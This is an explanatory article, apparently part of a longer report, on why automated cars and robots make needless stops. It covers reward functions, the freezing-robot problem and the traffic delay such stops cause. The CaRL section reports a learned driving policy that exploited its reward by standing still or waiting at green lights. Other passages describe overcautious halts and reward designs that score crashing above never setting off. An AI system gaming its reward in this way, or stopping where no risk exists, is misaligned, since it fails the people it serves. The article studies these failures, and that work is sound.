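$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

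One of these reward functions, for crossing an intersection, deducts 0.01 for every 0.2 s and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. A successful crossing that takes 4 s scores 0.8, crashing halfway scores −10.1, and standing still until the 20 s time limit scores −1. On average, driving scores better than standing still if the success rate is above about 0.835, or roughly five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 m long, so that threshold is about 0.11 km of driving per collision.

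Of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues could analyse, seven, including one for a racing game, gave a higher score to crashing halfway than to never setting off. The strictest of the nine scored driving above never setting off if the car averaged more than 1.02 km per collision. They estimated that this collision rate is 2,000 times that of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

The obvious fix is a larger collision penalty. As an illustration, if the rest of the reward stayed the same, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to bring the intersection reward up to about 2,000 km per collision, roughly the standard of the drunk teenager. A 5 s wait lowers the reward by 0.25 points, so with the original penalty, waiting is worthwhile if it removes a collision risk of more than about 2.3%. The larger penalty reduces that threshold to about 1.4 in a million, and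 a planner could easily assign that much risk to a person standing at the kerb.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all the outcomes of driving in money rather than arbitrary points. They note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a passenger's time is worth an assumed $20 an hour, a 5 s wait costs about 3 cents, so it would be worthwhile if its chance of preventing a death were more than about 1 in 420 million. Using money would therefore not be enough to eliminate needless stops. The calculation would also have to include injuries the stop could cause and the delay to other road users, but even a hundred delayed people would raise the threshold only to about 1 in 4 million.

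### When standing still scores best

A large penalty can also interfere with training. Software that has just begun to learn crashes often, so it may get the highest reward by not moving, and then it never gets the practice it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection and suggest starting with software that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that is raised to its full value as the driving improves.

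In the extreme case, the reward only penalises collisions, so the best possible score is zero and a parked car always gets it. *DriveMind* (2025), a paper on a reward method for automated driving, reports that software trained with such a reward ended up at near-zero speed. It also describes a richer reward whose large safety penalties led to driving that was often too conservative. *Trajectory First* (2025) shows the effect of changing only the size of the penalty, in an experiment outside driving where a robot had to press a button. After a large increase in the collision penalty, robots trained with one learning method never touched the button. A method that first searched for promising movements still solved the task, which supports the idea that a better starting point helps.

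Besides a heavy collision penalty, a reward that a car can earn while stationary can also lead it to stand still. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained software with an older reward that gives points at every moment for a suitable speed, position and heading. When they used more data for each update, the software got stuck standing still on many routes, because a stationary car still earned points for its position and heading. In some runs it learned to wait at green lights, since it could get the full speed reward by standing at the next red one.

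Jaeger and colleagues replaced this with a reward for the share of the route completed, up to 100 points. A collision ends the run and deducts 1 extra point. They kept this deduction small so that software at the start of training would not score lower by setting off than by staying still. With the larger updates, the driving score was 38 with the new reward and 2 with the old one. With smaller updates, the old reward did better, at 34 against 21.

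The new reward would fail the check by Knox and colleagues, since a car that crashes halfway earns 49 points and a parked car earns none. But most of what the car loses by crashing is the reward for the rest of the route. The new reward does not directly penalise waiting, although the learning method favours earlier rewards to some extent. It therefore encourages the car to finish its route, but gives it only a weak incentive to avoid a needless stop of a few seconds.

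Penalising delay more heavily can make a car drive on when it should stop. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car whose lane is blocked by an obstacle. If the penalties for lack of progress add up to more than the collision penalty, the car scores better by hitting the obstacle than by waiting. The paper's own reward turns the ranking used in rulebooks into weights, and gives progress a high weight because a very low one could teach the car never to move. It also adds a penalty that grows as the car gets dangerously close to something, so the software is penalised before a crash happens.

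They tested this reward in simulated intersections without traffic lights. At the lowest traffic density, the added risk penalty cut the share of runs ending in a collision from 35.5% to 19.6%, while average speed rose slightly and no runs timed out. Giving safety more weight therefore doesn't necessarily make the car stop more. But the collision rate was still high, and the reward didn't cover yielding to pedestrians at crosswalks.

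Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, did test crosswalks. They trained many copies of the same software to drive among one another on a map of Tartu in Estonia, and gave each vehicle a random collision penalty of

$$C\,(1 + 0.1v)$$

where *C* is between 0 and 1 and *v* is the speed in m/s. Reaching a waypoint, about 5 s of driving away, earns 0.25. At 10 m/s, a collision costs a vehicle with *C* = 1 as much as eight waypoints, while a vehicle with *C* = 0.1 loses less than it earns from one. The penalty clearly affected behaviour. Vehicles with *C* below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs would include one.

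For the crosswalk tests, Sisask and colleagues set *C* to its maximum. The car stopped in 39% of the 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting to cross. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. Even the highest penalty in the range did not make the car stop for every pedestrian. The software had learned to avoid collisions, but its reward had no term for yielding. None of the scenes contained a bystander, so the tests could not show whether the car would stop needlessly.

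Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving past pedestrians who are waiting to cross. Its effect would depend on how the software decides who is waiting. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) uses a similar penalty to model human drivers. The driver loses 30 points for entering the crossing without yielding to a nearby pedestrian and 0.5 points for each unit of time, so yielding is better if the wait is under 60 units. Every pedestrian in that model earns a reward for reaching the other side, so being nearby is good evidence of wanting to cross. On a real street, nearby pedestrians often don't want to cross, so a penalty based on nearness would cause needless stops, as the position rule in *Risk Management Core* does.

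## The freezing-robot problem

A planner that rejects every movement above a risk limit can be left with no permitted movement. Robotics researchers call this the freezing-robot problem, and encountered it in robots that drive through museums, cafeterias and hospitals. Trautman and Krause (2010) explained in *Unfreezing the robot* that once the surroundings exceed a certain level of complexity, the planner classes all forward paths as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive manoeuvres. A usable path typically exists, so the stop is a planning failure, and it can happen even when every sensor works properly. Some later authors also use the name for a separate problem, in which people hold up a robot by always going first.

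### How separate predictions close every path

*Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) calls the design of nearly every such robot before 2010 *predict-then-act*. The software forecasts separately where each person will go, and the planner then looks for a way between the forecasts. Each forecast covers a range of positions, which widens the further ahead the software predicts.

A common forecasting tool, the Kalman filter, combines a simple model of motion with each new measurement. The future has no measurements yet, so the filter has only the model, and its uncertainty grows with every step. For a person who walks at a roughly steady velocity with small random changes, the variance of their sideways position *t* seconds ahead is

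$$\sigma^2(t) = \sigma_0^2 + \sigma_v^2 t^2 + \frac{q\,t^3}{3}$$

The first term comes from the error in the person's current position, the second from the error in their velocity, and the third from future random changes in their motion. This illustration uses invented values of 0.1 m for σ₀, 0.2 m/s for σ_v and 0.1 m²/s³ for *q*.

| Time ahead | Standard deviation | Width of the band that contains the person with 95% probability |
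|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.29 m | 1.1 m |
| 2 s | 0.66 m | 2.6 m |
| 3 s | 1.13 m | 4.4 m |
| 4 s | 1.67 m | 6.5 m |

Suppose three people walk towards a robot along a corridor 6 m wide, at 1 m, 3 m and 5 m from one wall. One second ahead, their bands have gaps of nearly 0.9 m between them. Two seconds ahead, the bands overlap and reach from wall to wall, so any path that meets the group then or later crosses at least one band. If there were only one person, in the middle of the corridor, the band would take about 4 s to reach both walls.

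The risks also add up across people. If a path has an independent 10% chance of touching each of four people, the chance of touching at least one is 34%. A planner with a 30% limit would accept the path with three people present but reject it with four.

### Why better forecasts are not enough

The natural remedy is to narrow the uncertainty bands. Some researchers built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Others held the uncertainty at a small constant value, because they expected the robot to get new measurements and replan before it reached anybody. In *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation*, Nayak and Eskandarian (2025) feed probabilistic forecasts from a group of neural networks into the planner, because a forecast of a single future can be overconfident and make the robot unsafe.

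Reducing the uncertainty in predictions of each pedestrian's path helps prevent freezing in a sparse crowd. Trautman and Krause argued that in a dense crowd, the individual predictions and their uncertainty have little to do with the problem, and even a robot with perfect predictions of each person can get stuck.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a doctoral thesis, gives the reasoning. The planner minimises an expected cost, made up of the length of the robot's path and penalties for collisions. If it knows everybody's future path exactly, the expectation drops out:

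$$J(f^{R}) = c\left(f^{R}, \bar z^{1}, \dots, \bar z^{n}\right)$$

Here *f*ᴿ is the robot's path and the *z̄* are the known paths of the *n* people. The robot has to fit its path into the space those paths leave free. Each added person takes up some of that space and can never improve the best remaining path. Uncertainty about where people will go only enlarges the area they might occupy, so if the robot finds no path with perfect knowledge, there is no reason to expect it to find one with less.

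In an invented example, four people, each 0.5 m wide, walk abreast towards a 0.6 m wide robot in a corridor 4 m wide, with equal gaps of 0.4 m between them and at the walls. A perfect forecast shows five gaps, all too narrow, so the robot stops or retreats. But if the two people in the middle each moved 0.2 m outwards, the middle gap would be 0.8 m and the robot could pass. People routinely make room for one another in this way. Trautman's thesis shows it in a recording from a university building in Zurich, where a group walking shoulder to shoulder spreads out when somebody approaches from the other direction.

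The claim depends on what "perfect" means. These forecasts give the paths people would take if the robot's movements did not affect them. A forecast that included their response to the robot would show the middle gap opening. Making the forecasts more accurate therefore does not help unless they include that response. The thesis also concludes that the cost grows without limit as people fill a fixed area, but this gives little indication of the density at which a particular robot gets stuck. That density depends on how the people are arranged, since a few walking abreast can block a corridor that more people in single file would leave open.

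### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman and Krause account for people's responses by treating the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicting everyone's paths together. Trautman rejects the alternative of assuming that everyone will make way for whatever path the robot picks, because a robot that acted as if it controlled the crowd would be obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

They called the method interacting Gaussian processes (IGP). A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. Here, it gives a probability to each smooth path a person might take, based on where they have walked so far and where they are heading. The method starts from a separate prediction of this kind for every person and for the robot, and multiplies them together with an interaction term ψ:

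$$p(f^{R}, f^{1},\dots,f^{n} \mid z_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\psi(f^{R}, f^{1},\dots,f^{n})\prod_{i=R,1,\dots,n} p(f^{i}\mid z^{i}_{1:t})$$

The *f*s are paths, *z* stands for the positions measured up to time *t*, and *Z* scales the total probability to 1. The interaction term runs over every pair of agents, including pairs with the robot, and every future time step τ up to the planning horizon *T*:

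$$\psi = \prod_{i<j}\ \prod_{\tau=t}^{T}\left(1-\alpha\exp\left(-\frac{|f^{i}(\tau)-f^{j}(\tau)|^2}{2h^2}\right)\right)$$

(The thesis leaves out the square in its main formula but includes it where it plots the term.) The length *h* sets how much room two agents need, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the term penalises closeness. When α is 0.99, a pair of agents contributes a factor of 0.01 if they are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of *h*, 0.87 at 2*h* and 0.99 at 3*h*. The factors multiply, so two agents who stay at a distance of *h* for five time steps reduce the probability of that set of paths to about a hundredth. Sets of paths with near-collisions are therefore very improbable, but not impossible.

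To choose a movement, the software looks for the single most probable set of paths:

$$(f^{R*}, f^{1*},\dots,f^{n*}) = \arg\max\ p(f^{R}, f^{1},\dots,f^{n}\mid z_{1:t})$$

The robot takes the first step of its own path in that set. It then measures everyone's position again and repeats the calculation until it arrives. Finding the exact maximum is too hard, so the software draws many random sets of paths from the individual predictions and weights each set by ψ.

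In the corridor, ψ gives a low weight to a set in which the robot drives through the middle and nobody moves. It gives a higher weight to a set in which the two people in the middle step aside. If their individual predictions have a standard deviation of 0.4 m, a shift of 0.2 m makes each person's position only about 12% less likely, and the higher weight from ψ can outweigh that. When it does, the robot heads for a gap that does not exist yet.

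If the people do not step aside, new measurements show them holding their course. As the robot gets closer, this evidence should outweigh the initial expectation that they will cooperate, and the robot goes around them or stops. The robot therefore needs enough time and space to correct a wrong prediction.

An early test used ten scenes from the Zurich recording. The planner was given a real pedestrian's start and end points and had to find a way through the same crowd. Averaging the ten results printed in the thesis gives path lengths of 370 pixels for IGP, 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that assumed no cooperation. That last planner's paths were thus only about 7% longer than the pedestrians'. Because the recorded crowd had already made room for the real pedestrian, the test could show whether a planner predicted the gap, but not whether people would make room for a robot.

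### The dining-hall study

Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, studied the problem in a student dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 m between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain while people fetched their lunch. Crowd density reached about 1 person per square metre, which in this setting meant people were shoulder to shoulder. Ceiling cameras tracked everyone, and the planner received tracking data for the five people most likely to collide with the robot. The researchers collected 488 runs from about 800 attempts over roughly three months.

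They compared five ways of driving:

- The noncooperative planner predicted each person's most probable path, allowing for several possible destinations, and planned around those paths.
- Basic IGP expected cooperation but assumed a single known destination for each person.
- Multiple-goal IGP expected cooperation and allowed for several destinations and uncertain arrival times.
- The reactive planner drove straight towards the goal and could only choose its speed, from 0 to 0.3 m/s.
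- Human operators steered the robot by remote control.

A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within 1 m of somebody, neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the test operator therefore pressed the emergency stop. In the thesis, walls count as well as people. Trautman, who had developed the IGP methods, made that judgement in every run. He also walked within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved around it.

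The overall figures strongly favour cooperation, but the planners faced different crowds, and multiple-goal IGP did a larger share of its runs at low densities. The last column corrects for this by applying each planner's unsafe rate in each density band to the mix of densities that the noncooperative planner faced.

| Way of driving | Runs | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, adjusted for density |
|---|---|---|---|
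| Noncooperative planner | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Basic IGP | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Multiple-goal IGP | 108 | 19% | 32% |
| Reactive planner | 80 | None, by design | – |
| Human operators | 85 | None, by design | – |

Trautman and colleagues report that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as multiple-goal IGP. Adjusting for crowd density reduces that ratio to about two, and reduces the advantage of basic IGP from a factor of 2.25 to about 1.5. The adjusted figures are rough because some of the density bands contain only a handful of runs.

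The comparison between basic IGP and the noncooperative planner is the best evidence for the original claim. Basic IGP was safer, even though its predictions of where individuals were going were cruder. The noncooperative planner used only the most probable path for each person, so growing uncertainty about those paths cannot explain its failures.

In most of those failures, the planner found no way through the crowd and, rather than freezing, tried to creep along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting something. Planning too cautiously around people thus led to more emergency stops. The reactive planner did freeze. When a run began at a density above 0.55 people per square metre, it hardly moved until the crowd had thinned out. It was always safe, but its travel time rose more than proportionally with density, while the other planners' times rose roughly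 in proportion.

Multiple-goal IGP's travel times were only slightly longer than the human operators' at most densities. These times cover only the runs the robot finished, so they make a planner that often fails look better than it is. The noncooperative planner's completed runs were also reasonably quick, because it mostly finished when the crowd happened to leave an opening.

The conference paper also overstates the crowd density the method can handle. It describes multiple-goal IGP as comparable with human operators near 1 person per square metre, but all five of the method's runs in the two highest density bands were unsafe. The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), puts the limit near 0.8, which fits the data better.

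### Other ways through a crowd

Another remedy, *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020), tries to keep the robot out of places where it would freeze, without depending on people to make room. The software tracks the people in view of the robot's camera and picks out those who are heading across its path. It predicts where they will be a short time later and draws the smallest convex outline around those positions. The robot then turns by the smallest angle that avoids this zone, and a learned policy handles ordinary collision avoidance.

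Frozone reports that its method cut the rate of freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios, compared with earlier methods. The method is designed for crowds of up to about 1 person per square metre, and the paper acknowledges that beyond a certain density, freezing is hard to avoid completely without human cooperation. The problem that Trautman and Krause described therefore remains in denser crowds. The method works as long as there is free floor to one side of the crowd.

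Learned policies can pick up cooperation from experience, but how cautious they are depends heavily on the crowds in their training. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, trained one reinforcement-learning method in several simulated settings and tested it on the Zurich recording. After training in a corridor with 15 people, it froze, taking a path more than a quarter longer than the real pedestrian's in 71% of runs and nearly 24 times as long in the worst run. After training with 5 people in the same corridor, it came within 21 cm of somebody in 21% of runs, closer than any two people in the recording had passed.

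The best version, trained using its original developers' method, did not freeze but still came too close in 17% of runs. A newer form of IGP came too close in 5%. The recorded people could not react to any of these robots, so Trautman and Patel treat such tests as a way to rule methods out, not to prove that they work. Tests with simulated people who do react can also be misleading. The developers of the learned policy had seen no collisions in their own simulation, which Trautman and Patel attribute to simulated people who give way too readily.

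*Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) finds that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlled densities or test the robot at densities absent from its training. It is therefore unclear whether their success would carry over to denser crowds.

Two other recent methods use the movement of the crowd. In *HiCrowd* (2026), the robot follows a group of people going its way and uses the space they open up. The method combines reinforcement learning with a controller that optimises the robot's next movements. On recorded and synthetic crowds, it succeeded more often and froze much less than the methods it was compared with, which tended to get stuck when a dense crowd came the other way. Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments*, address the problem earlier, when choosing the route. Their robot has several places to visit,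 for example in a museum, and the planner uses predictions of where people will walk to avoid congestion.

### How far the comparison with a car holds

A car at an unsignalized crossing can freeze for the same reason as a robot in a cafeteria. If its planner predicts each pedestrian separately and assumes they are unaffected by the car, it has to wait for a gap that appears by chance. Suppose pedestrians reach the crossing at random and the car sets off only when nobody will arrive for the next 6 s. With one pedestrian every 10 s on average, the mean wait is about 2 s. With one every 2 s it is 32 s, and with one every second it is more than six minutes. The wait grows much faster than the number of people, as the reactive planner's travel time did.

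One bystander can be enough to make a car stop needlessly. The robot in the corridor froze once the forecasts covered every path, but a car keeping to its lane has only one path. With the invented figures from the table of widening bands, someone 1 m from the edge of the lane has a 27% chance of being past that edge in 4 s. A car at 50 km/h must start braking about 4 s before it reaches the crossing to stop comfortably. Better individual prediction would help here, contrary to what Trautman and Krause found for crowds, because a perfect forecast removes the reason to stop if the person is going to stay on the pavement.

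Having to stay in a lane also rules out most of the remedies for a car. Frozone needs free space beside the crowd, and HiCrowd needs people moving in the robot's direction, while pedestrians at a crossing move across the car's path. A car can avoid a busy crossing by taking another street, much as the museum robot changes its tour, but once it is approaching the crossing, it can mainly choose its speed. This makes it most like the reactive planner that stalled.

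Anticipating cooperation is the remedy that could still apply, but it is much riskier in a car. The dining-hall robot had a top speed of 0.3 m/s and could stop from it in about half a second, so it could drive towards a gap that did not exist yet and give up if people did not move. A car at 50 km/h is 46 times as fast, carries about 2,100 times as much kinetic energy per kilogram, and needs about 21 m to stop even with hard braking. By the time a pedestrian's behaviour shows that they are not going to make way, the car may no longer be able to stop. Even if the expectation were wrong only one time in a hundred, that error could kill a pedestrian, whereas the robot would only have to make an emergency stop.

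Crossings also differ from dining halls in law. Nobody in a dining hall has priority, and IGP's interaction term is symmetrical, so it penalises closeness regardless of who ought to move. At a German crossing, a pedestrian who recognisably wants to cross has priority over the car. Many people will nevertheless wait if a car keeps coming, because they are afraid of being hit. A planner that followed the most probable set of paths could therefore choose the one in which the car drives on and the pedestrian waits. Even if that prediction were accurate, the car would have failed to yield. The joint model would then amount to the one Trautman rejected, in which everyone gives way to the machine.

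A developer could make the interaction term unequal, so that the car has to adapt its path to anyone with priority and anticipates only what people without priority will do. The car would still have to drive slowly enough to stop if it anticipated wrongly. At 5 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and gentle braking, it stops within about 1.2 m. At that speed it could test whether a group standing in the road will part, much as the dining-hall robot did. It should not do this to people waiting to use the crossing, because they have priority however slowly the car approaches.

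## What needless stops do to traffic

A needless stop delays the car's own passengers by a few seconds, and on an empty street it delays no one else. On a busy street, the drivers behind also have to slow down or stop, including some who never saw the pedestrian.

### The delay from a single stop

In this illustrative calculation, an automated car is doing 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) on a street with one lane in each direction. It brakes at 2 m/s² for somebody who is not going to cross, stands still for 4 s and accelerates back to 50 km/h at 1.5 m/s². Braking takes 6.9 s and accelerating takes 9.3 s, so the whole manoeuvre lasts 20.2 s and covers about 113 m. At a steady 50 km/h, the car would have covered that distance in 8.1 s. It has lost about 12 s, and only a third of that while standing still. For a speed *v*, a wait *w*, braking *a* and acceleration *b*, the loss is

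$$D = w + \frac{v}{2}\left(\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b}\right)$$

Suppose the drivers behind can't overtake and they pass the crossing 2 s apart once the first car moves off. If cars arrive every 6 s, each driver loses 4 s less than the driver ahead. The losses are about 12, 8, 4 and 0 s, or 24 vehicle-seconds in total. If cars arrive every 3 s, each driver loses only 1 s less than the driver ahead, and the stop delays 13 cars by a total of 79 vehicle-seconds.

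| Cars arrive every | Cars per hour | Cars delayed | Total delay | Time until the last delayed car passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 360 | 2 | 16 vehicle-seconds | 14 s |
| 6 s | 600 | 4 | 24 vehicle-seconds | 18 s |
| 3 s | 1,200 | 13 | 79 vehicle-seconds | 36 s |
| 2.5 s | 1,440 | 25 | 153 vehicle-seconds | 60 s |

(The last column counts from the moment when the first car would have passed without stopping.)

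The delay climbs because the spare time between cars is what absorbs it, and a fuller road has less of it. With an arrival every *h* seconds and a departure every *s* seconds, the total is roughly

$$\frac{D^2}{2(h-s)} + \frac{D}{2}$$

As *h* approaches *s*, the first term grows without limit. At one arrival every 2 s, the queue doesn't clear until traffic thins out. The total also grows with the square of *D*. If the car hesitates for 8 s instead of 4 s, it loses a third more time itself, but the total at one arrival every 3 s rises from 79 to 138 vehicle-seconds.

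Each driver stops a car's length behind the car ahead, so the point where cars have to brake moves backwards along the street. Traffic engineers call this moving boundary a shockwave. If a car arrives every 3 s, the first four or five stop and the rest only slow down. If the queue reaches a junction, it also delays drivers who were not going to pass the crossing.

Slowing down without stopping causes far less delay. A car that brakes from 50 to 30 km/h at the same rate and immediately speeds up again loses about 1.3 s. If one car arrives every 3 s, the total delay across all cars is under 2 vehicle-seconds.

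The calculation assumes that only the first car stops for the pedestrian. If the person stays at the kerb and the next cars run the same software, each may stop in turn. If each car takes up 7 m of the queue, moving up to the crossing takes about 4 s. The wait takes another 4 s, so at best one car gets away every 8 s, or 450 an hour. With 600 cars an hour arriving, the queue grows by two or three cars a minute until the person leaves. A fleet differs in this way from a single hesitant human driver, whose followers would drive past the pedestrian.

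### Simulations of yielding and of mixed traffic

Researchers have mostly simulated yielding to pedestrians who cross. Their results are still relevant to needless stops, because the drivers behind lose the same time whether or not anyone crosses.

In an early study, *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Encountering Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crossings*, Chen, Zhao and Peng (2017) examined how much time an automated car needs to lose when it yields. They used sensor recordings from university buses in Ann Arbor, Michigan, covering 2,973 passes at one busy campus crossing. From these, they modelled how fast people walk in front of an approaching vehicle and built a model driver as the human benchmark. The automated car used a "soft-yield" strategy, in which it brakes gently and then rolls towards the crossing at a lower speed, timed to arrive when the pedestrian has finished crossing. In 50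 simulated runs, it took on average 70% as long as the model driver and hit nobody.

The conditions were easy. The car started 30 m away at 5 m/s (18 km/h), so it needed 6 s to reach the crossing even without braking. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s needs the same 6 s to cross the 9 m road, so the car often hardly had to slow. Each run had one pedestrian and no following traffic. The benchmark driver was based on buses, and the soft-yield strategy came from measurements of human drivers, so the study compared two models of human driving. Fifty runs without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 6%. The study is more useful for its warning that a car that drives too conservatively may pass the emergency-braking test of Euro NCAP, Europe's new-car safety programme, and still cause congestion and road rage.

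In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a 750 m road through a university campus in Charlotte, North Carolina, with one signalized intersection and seven crossings between junctions. They used Wi-Fi logs and 21 minutes of video to estimate demand at 2,223 pedestrians and 202 vehicles an hour. They compared three arrangements for the seven crossings: no signals, with drivers yielding to pedestrians; signals on a fixed 62 s cycle; and signals controlled by software trained to adapt their timing to the traffic.

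| Average wait | No signals, drivers yield | Fixed signals | Adaptive signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, observed demand | 20.7 s | 31.3 s | 20.8 s |
| Pedestrians, observed demand | 2.1 s | 5.9 s | 2.1 s |
| Vehicles, doubled demand | 25.9 s | 42.6 s | 20.5 s |
| Pedestrians, doubled demand | 2.2 s | 6.0 s | 2.0 s |

Drivers who yielded to everyone crossing waited less than drivers at fixed signals, even when demand doubled. But doubling demand raised the wait without signals by a quarter, while the wait with adaptive signals stayed level. The average number of situations in which a driver and a pedestrian had to negotiate who went first also rose, from 1.8 at half the observed demand to 28.1 at 2.5 times the observed demand. With the adaptive signals, Poudel and colleagues saw queues spill back from one crossing to the next at high demand.

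These waits understate the delay a stop causes. The simulation counted a vehicle as waiting only below 0.2 m/s, so it would record little more than 4 s of the 12 s lost in the illustrative stop. The figures also include time spent at the signalized intersection, so they don't isolate the delay at the crossings. Traffic was also light, averaging one vehicle every 18 s, which leaves plenty of time for a queue to clear.

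In *Complete Street Design informed by Multi-Agent Simulation*, Hegde, Khakpour and colleagues (2026) built a simulator for comparing street layouts. They used it to model a constant stream of vehicles on a street with one lane each way, with pedestrians crossing five times at the same point. Each crossing produced a queue that travelled upstream and then dissolved. Traffic recovered most smoothly when all the vehicles were automated and most unevenly when all had human drivers.

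Smoother recovery could offset part of the delay from extra stops. In the illustrative calculation, if the followers leave 1.5 s apart instead of 2 s, a stop with arrivals every 3 s causes 55 vehicle-seconds of delay instead of 79. Automated cars could then make about 44% more stops for the same total delay. But nearly every follower would have to be automated. The advantage also comes from Hegde and colleagues' model of how automated vehicles follow one another, which assumes a cooperative form of cruise control. Vehicles in the simulator yield only after a pedestrian has begun to cross, so they never stop for a bystander.

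The most favourable figures for automated traffic come from *AFiM* (2021), in which Friedrich, Mayerhofer and colleagues simulated the List district of Hannover, Germany, with 84 junctions and traffic based on the city's detector counts. The automated vehicles had five driving styles, from "aggressive", with a gap of 0.5 s to the vehicle ahead, to "super defensive", with a gap of 1.5 s and in one version a top speed of 40 km/h. When all vehicles were automated and aggressive, capacity rose by about 4%, from roughly 1,700 to 1,760 vehicles an hour. Travel times fell by between 15% and 75%, depending on the driving style and the share of automated vehicles. The project's measure of collision risk fell most, by 75%, when 80% of vehicles were automated and used the most defensive style with the 40 km/h cap.

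The driving styles differed only in following gaps and top speed. "Defensive" did not mean stopping for more pedestrians, so this result does not prove that caution does not slow traffic. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the shorter travel times to stronger acceleration. They calibrated the automated vehicles on a dataset with accelerations of up to about 6 m/s², compared with 2.5 m/s² for human drivers. At 6 m/s², a car reaches 50 km/h in 2.3 s, which most taxi passengers would find uncomfortable. The risk measure also assumed that two automated vehicles never collide, which partly explains why risk fell as their share grew.

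Another part of the project suggests that passengers prefer gentle driving to brisk driving. Ten university employees rode in a test car on a disused airfield while a headset showed them a junction where the car had to give way to a pedestrian or cyclist. From 50 km/h, they wanted the car to start braking 66 m before the stop line on average, and considered about 42 m the latest acceptable point. Stopping evenly over 66 m means braking at only 1.5 m/s². In the illustrative calculation, this gentler braking raises the car's own loss from 12.1 to 13.4 s and also delays the traffic behind it somewhat more, so the total at one arrival every 3 s rises from 79 to about 96 vehicle-seconds.

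### Robotaxis that blocked the road

Driverless taxis have blocked traffic many times, but pedestrians at crossings are seldom the recorded cause. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 publicly documented cases, some of which summarise repeated incidents, but none describes a stop for a pedestrian at a crossing. The cases include vehicles that obstructed emergency services, vehicles that parked badly in a storm, and a group of about ten that stopped in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach in 2023.

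The share in the list is therefore zero, but this is not an estimate for the road as a whole, because Tandon and colleagues chose cases that illustrate several kinds of failure, and not every case is a blockage. Two of the broadest entries, on cars that "stop suddenly" and on repeated unplanned stops in traffic lanes, don't give a cause, so some of those stops may have been for pedestrians.

San Francisco's records of unexpected stops also don't show what the cars were stopping for. City transport and fire officials documented dozens of unexpected stops that impeded traffic in the months before August 2023, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. That August, the state approved commercial service by Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project.

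The causes of the largest recent blockages are clearer. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights and stranded Waymo cars across the city. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo would not tell a public hearing how many had stalled. In a later filing, Waymo acknowledged two cases in which emergency crews had to move its cars by hand during the peak of the outage. San Francisco's comments to the regulator counted three events that directly affected the fire department's response, but acknowledged that the city's records were incomplete.

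*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that holiday gridlock in the same city on 4 July 2026 left Waymo cars idling until their batteries ran out, and that they then blocked traffic for hours. The mayor raised the matter with the state, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). Neither event began with a car stopping for a pedestrian.

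More such events are likely as fleets grow. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo's expansion had reached 15 US cities and was continuing, while its cars still met situations they weren't prepared for. Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) summarised a CNN investigation that covered hundreds of incidents, including stalled cars that needed police help and the opposite fault, cars that failed to yield to pedestrians. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

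Short needless stops are unlikely to enter any of these records. A driver who loses 8 s behind a stopped robotaxi has no reason to call the police or a newspaper. California's regulator, the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), defines stoppage events as situations in which automated vehicles "have stopped and are not moving when they should be". Read literally, that covers a needless stop, but somebody has to decide whether the car should have been moving. Companies also did not have to submit details of such events before the commission adopted new reporting rules. Waymo has argued that, without expert review of each event, it is not always possible to tell whether a stopped car really needed help from its remote staff.

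Video gives a closer view of ordinary driving than the official record does. Barry Brown, a professor at Stockholm University who studies recordings of self-driving cars with colleagues, found that the cars most often responded to an unusual situation by stopping. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, which he wrote in January 2024, describes halts in ordinary scenes, such as a four-way stop where another driver was slow to move off, or a traffic cone slightly out of place. Developers have since changed the cars a good deal, and Brown gives no rate per kilometre, but his account suggests that short, unnecessary halts happened far more often than the official record shows.

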